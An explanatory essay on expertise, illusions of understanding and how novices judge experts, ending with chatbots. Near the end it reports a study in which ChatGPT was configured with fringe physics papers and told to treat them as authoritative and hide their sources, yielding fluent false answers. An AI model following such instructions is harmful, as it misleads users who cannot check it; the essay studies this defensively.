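In the fire task, the label corresponds to the light, and the combination of wind and slope to the tone. Students who knew the label and a few exceptions were rarely wrong, so they had few errors to learn from when the diagram appeared.

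The researchers suggest that students drifted back to the shortcut through retrospective revaluation, which means losing confidence in one cue after learning that its companion predicts the outcome on its own. A man who gets a rash after eating prawns and peanuts together may suspect both. If peanuts alone then give him a rash, he will suspect the prawns less, even though he hasn't eaten them again. Similarly, students may have lost confidence in wind and slope when the label predicted 24 fires in a row. The comparison is looser than the one with blocking, because wind and slope were still on the screen.

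Those 24 easy trials also limit what the experiment shows about late explanations. Students who saw the diagram halfway through went straight into a run of fires on which their old rule always worked, so it was a particularly bad time to persuade them to give it up.

Later work suggests that people will give up a shortcut under better conditions. In *Error-driven knowledge restructuring in categorization*, Kalish, Lewandowsky and Davies concluded from three more experiments that learners must be dissatisfied with what they know and have a usable alternative before they switch. In *Ad hoc category restructuring*, people learned to sort seemingly arbitrary words into groups that each had a hidden theme tied to a purpose, such as things to take camping. They switched to using the themes when the experimenters revealed them at the end of training. Such a theme is easy to use immediately, whereas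 students shown the fire diagram still had to work out how much wind outweighs how much slope.

### Chess masters who missed a shorter win

The students were beginners, so perhaps they kept the shortcut because they knew nothing else well. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) tested strong chess players instead. They gave the players a position with two ways to force checkmate and unlimited time to find the shortest win. One was the smothered mate, a famous pattern that young players learn early, and it took five moves. The other was less familiar but took only three.

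All the grandmasters found the three-move win, compared with half of the International Masters (the next rank down), 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters. Those who missed it then saw almost the same position, with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate was impossible. This time they all found the three-move win, so they had already known how to do it when they missed it.

Bilalić and colleagues also gave the second position to weaker players and compared the two sets of results. With the familiar mate on the board, International Masters did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did without it. A gap that size normally separates a strong expert from an average club player. Candidate Masters also matched average players, but that means little because both groups scored zero. Four other problems, however, produced a similar gap.

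The players who failed all looked for something shorter after finding their first answer, typically for eight or nine seconds, while the grandmasters needed about seven to find it. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, tracked the eyes of expert players and found that a first idea keeps drawing attention to whatever fits it, even when players believe they are looking for alternatives. Psychologists call this kind of fixation einstellung, a German word. Bilalić and McLeod (2014) describe players' disbelief on learning that there had been a quicker mate, including one who insisted that it must have been a different problem.

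Twelve other strong players, who had seen both solutions, predicted that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one. In fact, 18% of Masters and no Candidate Masters found it. An expert who is asked how likely another expert is to have missed something may therefore give an answer that is much too reassuring.

These players had overlooked the better solution. A third chess experiment is closer to the case of the students, who had seen the better rule and not adopted it. Twelve specialists in one line of play correctly rejected a standard plan because a bishop stood on the wrong square. They then saw a position where the bishop was still there but other changes made the plan work again. Most of them thought of the plan and dismissed it. Four of the five grandmasters eventually chose it, but none of the other seven players did.

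Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the way to avoid inflexibility is "not less expertise but more". They point out that there was an exception among the fire commanders too, a senior expert who solved the problem that misled all the others. But expertise is not the same as years of experience. Chess players earn their ranks by results, and the commanders who gave contradictory answers had plenty of experience.

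### How easily expertise breaks

In *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, Kilov (2020) compares expertise to software that seems reliable until it has to process unusual data. He argues that experts often cannot apply their skill in a neighbouring domain or adjust to a change within their own, and that novices sometimes outperform them when circumstances are new.

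Some of Kilov's evidence is about how narrow skills are. Expert Tetris players were better than other people at mentally rotating Tetris pieces, but no better at rotating other shapes. Among surgeons, neither years of practice nor the number of keyhole operations performed predicted scores on a virtual-reality simulator of keyhole surgery. Kilov does not take this as a reason to doubt surgeons, and it may be a better reason to doubt that the simulator measures their skill.

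The case most like the students' comes from tax, where expert accountants were worse than novices at using a new law that had made a familiar rule on deductions obsolete. When experimenters changed the rules of bridge, expert players' play also suffered more than novices' did. However, Bilalić and colleagues note that the bridge experts still outplayed the novices, and that a game with new rules is partly a new game.

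Kilov counts the chess studies as further evidence but does not mention the grandmasters who found the better move. With them included, the studies support only the narrower claim that a familiar answer can mislead even very good players, though less often as they get stronger. The tax example is still useful to clients, who need no knowledge of tax to ask an accountant whether the rules on a question have changed recently.

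### Checking specialists after a little training

In some tasks, brief instruction is enough for a direct check. Lewandowsky and colleagues mention a study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, a skill that could take up to a million trials to learn on the job. Once someone had worked out what to look for, minimal instruction with a few simple diagrams was enough for novices to match highly skilled experts.

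Predicting fires is harder, and a person who has studied the flame diagram for an hour should not overrule a commander on a close call. But a novice can learn enough physics from the diagram to check a commander by asking about the same fire under both labels. This can expose a contradiction in the commander's answers, even if the novice can't tell which answer is right.

The timing of training matters. A volunteer who starts by watching commanders may pick up their shortcut, since it fits most of what the commanders do, and then keep it after someone explains the physics. Larrick and Feiler compare people stuck in such habits to a driver who always takes the usual way home and so never learns how long the other roads take.

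The volunteer can't reliably tell from good marks on practice cases whether the training has worked. To check, the volunteer needs unfamiliar cases in which the usual answer is wrong, and will probably have to get them from someone who knows the field well enough to write them.

Another option is an aid that stays in place. In 1997, Lewandowsky and colleagues proposed a computer display that would make the critical variables stand out for bushfire-fighters, alongside visual aids in training. In *The application of reduced-processing decision support systems*, novices made the kind of decisions an incident commander makes, and even those with training became more accurate only when the screen limited them to the most critical cues. A novice with a good display or checklist may catch errors that memory and a short course would miss. The results from the students who lost their display suggest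 that it would be unwise to take the checklist away after a few weeks of getting everything right.

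## People who feel they understand what others understand

A novice who cannot judge a claim can ask for a checklist or a second opinion, but must first notice that they cannot judge it. A feeling of not understanding is the natural warning, but in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), the psychologists Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb found that this feeling weakens slightly when people believe that somebody else understands.

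Sloman and Rabb made up natural phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock and a rare weather system with helium rain. They described each one briefly and said either that scientists understood it or that they did not. Readers then rated their own understanding of how it worked on a scale from 1 to 7. Readers got no explanation in either case, so whether scientists understood the phenomenon should not have affected the ratings.

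It did affect them in all four experiments, which had nearly 700 participants between them. Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) gives average ratings for three of the experiments:

| Experiment | People | Scientists understand it | They understand it, but it is secret | Scientists do not understand it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 69 | 2.42 | – | 1.79 |
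| Second | 106 | 1.93 | 1.77 | 1.63 |
| Fourth | 257 | 2.10 | – | 1.90 |

The largest difference, 0.63, is about a tenth of the scale's range, and the other two are half that or less. The ratings support a milder claim than Sloman and Rabb's hypothesis that people fail to distinguish their own knowledge from other people's. Most readers knew that they did not understand glowing rocks, but they felt a little less ignorant if a scientist understood them.

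In the second experiment, some readers learned that scientists understood the phenomenon but could not share their knowledge because it was a government secret. Sloman and Rabb conclude that other people's knowledge raises the feeling of understanding only if it seems available. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The rating for secret knowledge was about halfway between the ratings in the other two conditions, and an experiment with 106 people could easily miss a small effect.

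The evidence against some simpler explanations is better. Readers might have claimed to understand to avoid looking foolish, or rated how understandable the phenomenon was instead of how well they understood it. In the third experiment, with 244 people, Sloman and Rabb told some that phenomena of this kind were easy to understand and others that they were hard. If either explanation were right, this should have changed the results, but it did not. In the fourth experiment, they shortened the descriptions and reminded readers that a description is not an explanation, but a difference of 0.20 remained. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, later found the same effect in China.

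### What people store and what they leave to others

Sloman and Rabb interpret their results through the idea of a community of knowledge, in which people rely on pointers to what others know. Sloman, Patterson and Barbey (2021), in *Cognitive Neuroscience Meets the Community of Knowledge*, give the example of someone who says "I know how to get to Montreal" but may only know how to get to the airport. The flight crew knows the rest, so the passenger doesn't need to.

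A pointer is an awareness, conscious or not, of where to find the missing knowledge. It can be precise, like knowing that an idea is in Einstein's manuscript on special relativity, or vague, like assuming that some physics professor must know. People with no idea where to look have only a placeholder, a mental note that somebody understands the subject. Sloman and colleagues suspect that the vast majority of the knowledge people use consists of placeholders.

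Relying on other people's knowledge lets people act on far more than any one person could store. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes laypeople's explanations as coarse and full of gaps, but adds that scientists may not be so different. He says science succeeds because scientists learn to draw on what others understand.

Depending on what others know also makes people vulnerable. Sloman and colleagues recount how an epidemic among the Polar Inuit killed many of the tribe's older members, who knew how to build a particular type of kayak, certain weapons and parts of the snow houses. The survivors could not work out how to make them and had to manage with poorer ways of hunting, travelling and keeping warm.

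Sloman and colleagues note that communities hold nonsense the same way they hold knowledge, with most members knowing little and trusting a source. Someone who trusts a crank may therefore feel as well informed as someone who trusts an expert.

Hardwig's layman knows he is relying on an expert, but Sloman and colleagues think people often don't notice that they are relying on anyone. If so, people will sometimes skip an indirect check, such as looking into an expert's record, because they don't realise there is an expert to check.

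Familiar words can have a similar effect. In an experiment that Sloman and colleagues describe, people learned that astronomers call a star "Carimaeric" if its size and brightness vary over time. They then read an exchange in which someone asked why a particular star varied and was told that it was Carimaeric. This answer explains nothing, since the word only means that the star varies, but people found it better if they believed the word was in common use. Mental health professionals showed a similar preference when the labels came from their own field.

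A patient who asks his doctor why his lower back hurts and hears that he has lumbago has learned only the medical word for lower back pain. He may go home satisfied because he assumes that doctors know what causes it.

### Rating, explaining and rating again

The feeling of understanding is much stronger for everyday objects than it was for glowing rocks. In classic experiments published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people believe they can explain how something works in more detail than they really can. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

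*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a procedure in which people first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, and then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them worked, with each step causing the next. They then answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, of facts such as capital cities, or of procedures such as cooking pasta.

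In *You Do Not Think Alone*, an interview with the journalist Gareth Cook, Sloman says that people on average rated their understanding of things like toilets and ballpoint pens near the middle of the scale, and that most then failed badly when they tried to explain them. He and his colleagues have repeatedly found that people lower their ratings after trying to explain something, whether it is an object or a political policy.

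Readers can try this with a flush toilet by rating their understanding from 1 to 7, writing down everything that happens between pressing the handle and the bowl refilling, and then rating themselves again. Many people will write that the handle releases water from the tank, which washes the bowl clean. That doesn't explain why the bowl empties or why it stops emptying. In one common design, the rush of water fills a bent pipe behind the bowl and turns it into a siphon, which draws the contents out until air gets in.

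The first rating may be too high partly because people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that somebody who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a speaker wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, people asked how well they understand a toilet may rate how well they can use one. Rozenblit and Keil's training with the scale should have reduced this confusion but may not have removed it. People also make this substitution outside the laboratory, where nobody trains them first.

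In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues (2023) found that people also lowered their ratings of how well they understood one thing after trying to explain something unrelated. A failed explanation seems to make people more modest in general, as well as showing them a specific gap. The size of the drop is therefore not a precise measure of what someone doesn't know about a particular object.

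People also overestimate their understanding of public issues. In the international survey reported in *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty* (2020), more than 70% of people said they could explain climate change, but only 41% could identify its correct definition and explanation from three options each. Recognising a correct explanation is easier than producing one, so probably even fewer could have explained climate change themselves.

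Education only partly protects people from overestimating what they understand. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), by the psychologist Matthew Fisher and Keil, compared how well people thought they could explain a topic with how they felt after explaining it. People with more education judged themselves accurately on generally familiar topics but overestimated themselves on topics related to their own college major. A third experiment traced this to people not realising how much of the detail they had forgotten.

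Studying a subject at college does not make someone an expert in it, so the result is weak evidence about practising specialists. It is more relevant to a chemistry graduate whose relatives ask whether a claim about food additives is true. She remembers having understood the subject, which may make her slower to notice that she can no longer check the claim.

### Search engines

If other people's knowledge can make people feel that they understand more, the internet might too, since it gives access to what millions of people know. Fisher, Goddu and Keil tested this in nine experiments, published in 2015. Half the participants searched online for answers to questions such as how a zipper works. The other half received the answers they would have found. Both groups then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without outside help.

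The people who had searched rated themselves higher, although both groups had seen the same information. The effect appeared even when the search turned up nothing useful. Sloman told Cook that people ought to feel smarter around Google, as long as they have access to it. That is a fair defence of feeling able to find an answer, but Fisher and his colleagues had asked what people could explain without help.

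Experiments by the psychologist Adrian Ward suggest that the effect has limits. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports that using Google made no difference to people who answered easy questions. With hard questions, it changed only their predictions of how well they would do in future. Ward's team suggests that people can tell fairly well whether they know the answer to a very easy or very hard question, so searching has more influence on questions of medium difficulty. In another experiment, some people used Google and others followed a direct link to the right Wikipedia page. The Google users were far more likely to misremember answers they had looked up as things they had already known.

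Attempts to repeat the work on search have had mixed results. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, found the effect again across four experiments. In the last one, people who saw a list of results with short previews before reading the explanations, but did not search themselves, became as confident as people who had searched. Eliseev and Marsh suggest that glimpsing the text makes it seem familiar when people read it properly a moment later. This could also explain Ward's result, because someone who follows a direct link sees no list of previews.

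*Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments* (Bittner and Storm, 2021) found no conclusive evidence that searching online changes how people judge their own knowledge. This was a conference poster, and inconclusive evidence does not rule out an effect, but the finding is a reason not to treat the original result as settled.

Mattes and Pieschl (2022), in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, measured how good people's explanations were, which the original experiments had not done. They had 166 people answer questions such as why Swiss cheese has holes, sometimes with the internet and sometimes without. People rated their confidence from 1 to 7 before and after writing each answer. Two raters, who did not know which answers had been written with internet help, scored them on a scale that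 also went up to 7.

Before writing, people overestimated their answers by 0.60 points with the internet and 0.25 without it. After writing, they overestimated them by 0.55 and 0.25 points. These differences are small, and they are statistically significant only because Mattes and Pieschl tested only for a difference in the direction they expected. An earlier experiment with the same kind of questions found clearer overconfidence when people used the internet, but the overconfidence did not extend to a later set of unrelated questions. So there is better evidence that searching makes people slightly overconfident in the answers they looked up than that it makes them feel more knowledgeable in general.

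Mattes and Pieschl also found that showing people the scoring guide brought their confidence closer to their performance. The guide gives a low score to an answer that lists facts without connecting them. To get the highest score, an answer has to cover all the important parts, show how they affect each other and state the conditions under which they do so. Some overconfidence may therefore come from having too low a standard for what counts as an explanation.

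### Chatbots

A search engine returns pages that the user has to read and combine, while a chatbot returns a finished explanation. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, predicts that illusions of understanding will grow as outside information becomes easier to get. One reason it gives is that people may trust a source so much that they mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

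If people feel they understand because they have access to knowledge, chatbots should increase the feeling at least as much as search engines do. If the feeling comes mainly from previews that make the text look familiar, a chatbot that gives one answer and no list of links should increase it less. Three recent experiments measured people's confidence or felt understanding when they used chatbots or similar systems. None measured how people rated themselves afterwards on unrelated topics, which would best separate these explanations.

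The most direct evidence about understanding comes from *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), in which 85 people worked on two learning tasks with either an ordinary chatbot or a system designed to make them think. With the ordinary chatbot, people learned the least but still felt strongly that they understood. One version of the other system used what the researchers call future-self explanations. It took more mental effort, but people's sense of how much they understood was closest to how much they actually did. A version that gave hints led to the most learning.

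Other researchers have measured confidence in answers, which is slightly different from a feeling of understanding. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,364 people in which participants who saw a language model's answers and its confidence levels became substantially more confident themselves. A good answer from a reliable source should make people more confident, but it is a problem when confidence also rises for wrong answers.

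*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026) reports that problem. Students who could consult ChatGPT freely became more confident even when some of its advice was wrong. They often over-relied on it, meaning they accepted its advice when it was wrong. They also showed more self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for successes and blame something else for failures. They accepted less wrong advice in a version of the task that made them reflect. The researchers suspect that smooth, complete-looking answers raise confidence, but they did not test this by varying how fluent the answers were.

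A more accurate chatbot would give its users fewer wrong answers, but also fewer chances to learn that they can feel sure and still be wrong. The fire commanders may have had the same problem with their shortcut.

### Whether confidence helps people catch errors

Confidence can be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making* (2008) compared people's answers before and after they searched the web. In the 905 cases where someone had an answer both times, 636 answers were right before the search and 750 were right afterwards. The share of people who felt confident or very confident rose from 62% to 96% among those who were right, but it also rose from 55% to 82% among those who were wrong.

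Suppose 100 people have searched, and 83 of them are now right, as in those 905 cases. At these rates, about 79 of the people who are right and 14 of those who are wrong feel confident. So about 15% of the confident people are wrong, compared with 17% of everyone, which means that feeling confident adds almost no evidence that they are right. Feeling unsure is more informative, because about three of the seven unsure people are wrong.

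Most of the other experiments measured how well people could explain something or how they rated themselves, and did not ask them to find a mistake in someone else's explanation. But being able to explain something is related to being able to spot such a mistake. Suppose a chatbot states that pressing the handle of a household toilet opens a valve at the bottom of the bowl. Someone who knows about the bent pipe will see that this is wrong, but someone who only feels familiar with toilets has nothing to compare it with, and the mistake fills a gap in their knowledge that they hadn't noticed.

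Writing an explanation without looking at the chatbot's answer is therefore a better test than asking yourself whether you understand. Copying the answer's wording would hide gaps in your understanding. If you can't explain part of the answer, that is strong evidence that you couldn't catch an error in it. A clear and complete explanation is weaker evidence that you could, because it can still be wrong, especially if you learned it from the answer you're checking.

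The woman who asked about paracetamol and warfarin could close the chat and write down why the interaction was supposed to be too small to matter. She might write a sensible sentence about a low dose and a weak effect, but by Mattes and Pieschl's standard she would also have to write down the conditions under which it was true. If she couldn't name any, she would know that her explanation wasn't enough to check the answer.

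## Jurors choosing between experts, and users deciding whether to believe a chatbot

People who cannot check an answer have to judge its source instead. Jurors often have to choose between experts who contradict each other. Suppose a factory worker sues his employer because he believes a solvent damaged his kidneys. His lawyers call a toxicologist who testifies that the solvent caused the disease, and the company calls another who testifies that it did not. The jurors know no toxicology and have no time to learn it.

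In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice could have good reason to believe one of two experts over the other. Plato raised a version of this question when he had Socrates ask whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Hardwig had argued that a layman can rationally trust an expert if he has reasons to, but he said little about how laymen get those reasons, and Goldman tries to explain how they do.

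He compares expert witnesses with eyewitnesses. Jurors did not see the crime, but they can learn whether each eyewitness was there and has good eyesight. He lists five kinds of evidence that might similarly help them judge experts: the arguments the experts offer, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

### Arguments

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can. The statement that the worker handled the solvent for nine years is exoteric, because jurors can look at his employment records. A statement about how much of the solvent a kidney can tolerate is esoteric. Experts' arguments are full of esoteric statements, and jurors also struggle to judge how strongly those statements support the conclusion, so they can seldom evaluate the experts directly by their arguments.

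Jurors may still learn something from how the argument goes. If the worker's expert answers every objection while the company's expert leaves several unanswered, the best explanation may be that the worker's expert knows more. They can draw this conclusion without knowing whether any of her answers are right. Quick, smooth replies may also suggest that an expert had already thought about the objections, but Goldman considers this a much weaker sign because a witness can be coached to reply smoothly.

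Levy (2024) is more doubtful in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts unless the experts also debate well. Similarly, Waters and Gobet argue in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* that the most effective expert witnesses in court communicate well, perhaps with great confidence, but may not know the most or be the most likely to be right. Jurors would do better to note which objections went unanswered than to compare how sure the witnesses sounded, though the lawyers largely decide which objections come up.

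### Agreement and credentials

The jurors might hear that other toxicologists agree with the worker's expert. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when this should sway them. Under this rule, new evidence multiplies the odds on a claim by a ratio: how likely the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how likely it is if the claim is false. When the worker's expert blames the solvent and a colleague agrees with her, that ratio has two parts:

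(chance that she blames the solvent if it is to blame ÷ chance that she blames it if it is not) × (chance that he agrees when she is right ÷ chance that he agrees when she is wrong)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the jurors start at even odds. The worker's expert would blame the solvent in 80% of the cases where it was to blame and in 40% of those where it was not. Her testimony doubles the odds, which raises the probability from 50% to 67%. The effect of a colleague's support depends on how he reached his opinion:

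| Colleague | Agrees when she is right | Agrees when she is wrong | Probability that the solvent is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67% |
| Always repeats what she says | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Usually sides with her, right or wrong | 80% | 80% | 67% |
| Goes through her reasoning critically | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Investigates separately, as accurately as she does | 80% | 40% | 80% |

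A colleague who would agree with her equally often whether she was right or wrong, whom Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector, adds no evidence. Ten such colleagues would leave the probability at 67%. If two independent experts as accurate as she is then testified for the company, they would outweigh her and all ten colleagues. Each would clear the solvent in 20% of the cases where it was to blame and in 60% of those where it was not, so each would divide the odds by three, and the probability would fall to 18%.

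In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that this principle about non-independent supporters is not always true. He thinks the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. One possible exception is a group of followers who chose their leader well. If ten students picked a teacher after watching several teachers succeed or fail, their loyalty is evidence that the teacher is good, even if they now repeat everything she says. The calculation above excludes this evidence because it treats the expert's accuracy as already known.

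For jurors, the harder problem is finding out how independent an expert's supporters are. Levy points out that scientists must constantly depend on one another. A biologist relies on evolutionary theory partly on trust, and drops whole lines of research because others in her field have abandoned them. How much dependence is healthy varies from field to field, and judging it takes expertise in the field. An opponent of a consensus can therefore always call it groupthink, and a novice will find it hard to tell whether the opponent is right.

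Credentials have the same weakness. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because examiners award a degree when they are satisfied that a student has mastered the discipline's methods and accepts its basic facts. If the discipline is unsound, its degrees are poor evidence of expertise.

Credentials also do little to help jurors choose between two witnesses who both have them. Judges have usually screened the evidence before jurors hear it. From 1923 to 1993, the governing American test admitted scientific testimony only if its underlying principle was generally accepted in its field. A 1993 Supreme Court decision kept general acceptance as one of four criteria and made peer review and publication another. These rules should keep out some bad science, but jurors must still decide cases in which two qualified people disagree.

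### Interests and track records

An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover than the quality of her work. Goldman cites a 1999 paper in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues compared published studies on new cancer drugs. Thirty-eight per cent of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

This does not prove that company money distorted anyone's judgment, because companies may mainly sponsor studies of drugs that already look promising. Either way, company studies rarely reach unfavourable conclusions, so a reader should discount a favourable one and pay more attention than usual to an unfavourable one.

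In the solvent case, both experts are probably paid, so their interests may cancel out. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to spot. Researchers who compete for funding may all exaggerate how strong their evidence is, and then even experts with no stake in the trial will repeat the exaggeration.

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. But a novice would seem to need knowledge of the subject to tell whether an expert's past answers were right. Goldman answers that a statement only experts can judge at one time (an "esoteric" statement) can later become one that anyone can check (an "exoteric" one). Few people alive today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to see. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell that the car starts after the mechanic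 has repaired it. Such successes are hard to attribute to luck when thousands of answers were possible. Once novices have identified a few experts this way, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend.

Jurors can't use this method on the toxicologists because they have no opportunity to collect the witnesses' records. In a case like this one, there may be no record to collect, because nobody will ever see directly whether the worker's kidneys would have failed without the solvent.

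Repairing a car is a "show-it" performance, which anyone can watch, while testifying about the cause of a disease is a "know-it" performance. *Psychological insights for judging expertise and implications for adversarial legal contexts* lists three obstacles for jurors faced with know-it testimony: they lack the knowledge to analyse it, experts struggle to explain their methods clearly, and court procedure limits how closely anyone can examine the evidence. According to the review, these difficulties contribute to wrongful convictions.

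It recommends paying attention to foundational validity, roughly whether a method works at all, and applied validity, roughly whether the expert used it properly in this case. For example, a juror might hope to hear how often toxicologists using the same method were right when the answer was already known.

Waters and Gobet would ask whether the witness could have become an expert at this task, since long practice helps only if the task is predictable and the feedback is good. Roulette players get instant, accurate feedback and can practice as much as they like, but they don't get better because the outcomes are unpredictable. A profession can meet both conditions for one task but not for another. Psychotherapists, for example, see quickly how a patient responds in a session but rarely find out whether their long-term predictions came true.

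A toxicologist who often testifies learns whether juries believed her but seldom whether she was right, so the feedback teaches her to persuade juries. Waters and Gobet conclude that putting too much trust in experts in court is probably unwise. They call people "respect experts" when their standing depends on their peers' opinion because no objective measure is available.

### Trust that grows from results

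People trusted experts long before anyone wrote down a list of criteria. *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* (Douven and Kriegeskorte, 2026) uses a computer model to show how such trust could arise without anyone reasoning about track records. The model began with the real answers of 376 Americans who had judged the probability of 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of which were true. Each person became an agent in the model, and each agent had an urn containing one ball for every agent, including itself.

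In each round, an agent picks a claim at random and draws a ball from its urn to decide whom to consult. The truth is then revealed, and the model compares the two answers by their squared errors. Suppose the claim is true, the agent gave it a probability of 60%, and the agent it consulted gave it 80%. Their errors are (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. The first agent adds another ball with the informant's number to its urn, which makes it slightly more likely to consult that informant again. If its own answer had been at least as good, it would have added a ball with its own number.

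After 1,000 rounds of a typical run, how often the others consulted an agent had a correlation of about 0.81 with that agent's accuracy across all the claims. When the agents instead drew from one shared urn that pooled everybody's experience, much like a public reputation, they found the most accurate agents faster.

The shared urn works because every ball in it records a comparison with the truth. A reputation based on people repeating each other's praise would be more like the support of the ten colleagues who always side with the worker's expert.

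Unlike jurors, the agents in the model see the right answer after every round. Douven and Kriegeskorte say that their aim is purely descriptive, so they do not claim to show when trust is justified. They report that agents do better by consulting others than by relying on themselves, but this result follows partly from how the model scores them. It credits an agent with the better of the two answers after the truth is known, so consulting someone can never lower the agent's score. A real person has to decide whose answer to use before finding out which is right.

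### Whether the criteria justify trust or only extend it

Levy thinks that the criteria on Goldman's list are good and that people use them, but he denies that they can lead a novice who doesn't know whom to trust to the right people. In his view, people use them to extend their trust from sources they already rely on to new ones. A juror who trusts universities may side with the witness who has a chair at one, while a juror who believes that universities serve industry can use the same criteria and side with the outsider.

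To use the criteria as philosophers hope, a novice would have to judge things only an expert in the field can judge, such as whether the field's members depend too much on each other. Levy compares this to epistemic trespassing, in which experts in one field make confident judgments about another. On his account, the criteria give the least help to the people who most need it, who trust the wrong sources or have no idea whom to trust.

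Doan Vu Duc, Quentin Hiernaux and Olivier Sartenaer objected that this commits Levy to "radical skepticism" about whether novices can gain knowledge from experts. Levy replied in *Knowledge about skepticism*, published in June 2026 in *Erkenntnis*, where his original paper had appeared. He writes that novices can gain knowledge from experts and be rationally justified in holding it. He doubts only that the criteria ground this knowledge in the way Goldman wanted.

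His argument is persuasive about agreement and credentials, where a novice has to trust somebody's account of how a field works. It is less persuasive about track records that anyone can see. A person who sees several eclipses happen when astronomers predicted gains a reason to trust astronomers without having trusted them before. The jurors in the solvent case have no such track record to check, so Levy's argument probably fits them better.

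### Chatbots that taught fringe physics

A chatbot user is in a similar position to the jurors but often hears only one witness. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) show how badly a chatbot can mislead in *Large language models eroding science understanding*. They made two altered versions of ChatGPT, one for questions about gravitational waves and one for the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that helps set the strength of electromagnetism. Physicists can measure this number, but no accepted theory explains its value.

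For each version, two physicists on the team chose ten papers from viXra, an online archive of work outside the scientific mainstream. The team uploaded the papers and instructed the chatbot to treat them as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. The team did not retrain the underlying model, GPT-5.1. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject, and the rest of the setup would take a few more hours.

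The altered chatbots gave long, fluent answers that contradicted the scientific consensus. When asked whether a deeper law explains the fine-structure constant, ordinary ChatGPT said that nobody had explained it yet. The altered version said yes and described ten explanations, including sphere packing, the golden ratio and knots in space. The two physicists marked the answers out of ten, and on the six questions about gravitational waves their marks averaged 7.9 for ordinary ChatGPT and 1.4 for the altered version. The physicists had also chosen the papers and written the questions, but the gap is much too large to come from slightly uneven marking.

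Collins and colleagues did not test the answers on any non-experts. They argue that lay users would not notice anything wrong, since the non-physicists on the team could not have seen the difference without help. This is plausible, but it is the opinion of people who already knew what the chatbots were for.

A careful reader who knew no physics could have found some clues. In one answer, the altered chatbot cites a theory that gives 136.85 for the inverse of the constant, and in another it cites formulas that give about 137.036. These values cannot both be exact. Despite the instruction about references, the answers also name authors and years, which a reader could have looked up. An experiment could show whether ordinary users would notice the mismatch or check the references.

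Physicists sometimes reject fringe work without finding the error in it. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) revisit a 2014 survey in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a fringe paper by a physics professor. One called it professionally done, but the physicists still chose not to study it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had achieved little in science, and the paper and journal drew on a small circle of people who cited each other. The paper also looked like a familiar type of attack on relativity.

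Most of these are indirect checks, and several resemble items on Goldman's list. They work for physicists because physicists know which names they should recognise. A novice can't treat an unfamiliar name as a warning sign, because they haven't heard of most good physicists either. A chatbot that combines ten papers into one answer can also omit the journals and authors, which leaves even an expert with less evidence to judge by.

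### The five kinds of evidence applied to a chatbot

A chatbot's arguments are weaker evidence than a witness's. It replies quickly and smoothly whether or not it is right, so users cannot judge from its manner how well it knows the subject. It also has no opponent unless the user supplies one, and a novice may not know what to object to. Collins and colleagues asked a group of chatbots to write up the discovery of a neutron star ten times as heavy as the sun in orbit with a giant black hole. Neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 suns, but only one or two of the chatbots pointed this out. Newer models may do better, but a user who knew no astronomy could not have raised the objection. Researchers have tried making two AI systems argue against each other so that the user does not have to supply the objections.

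Asking the same chatbot again may not reveal a mistake. The altered physics chatbots gave answers with much the same meaning each time, so asking five times would only have made a user more confident in a wrong answer. Ordinary ChatGPT would have contradicted them, although it ran on the same model, because it had neither the fringe papers nor the instructions. But ChatGPT would have been much less useful for catching an error in the underlying model, since both versions would probably have made it. Before counting a second chatbot's agreement as support, a user therefore needs some reason to think it would have disagreed if the first had been wrong.

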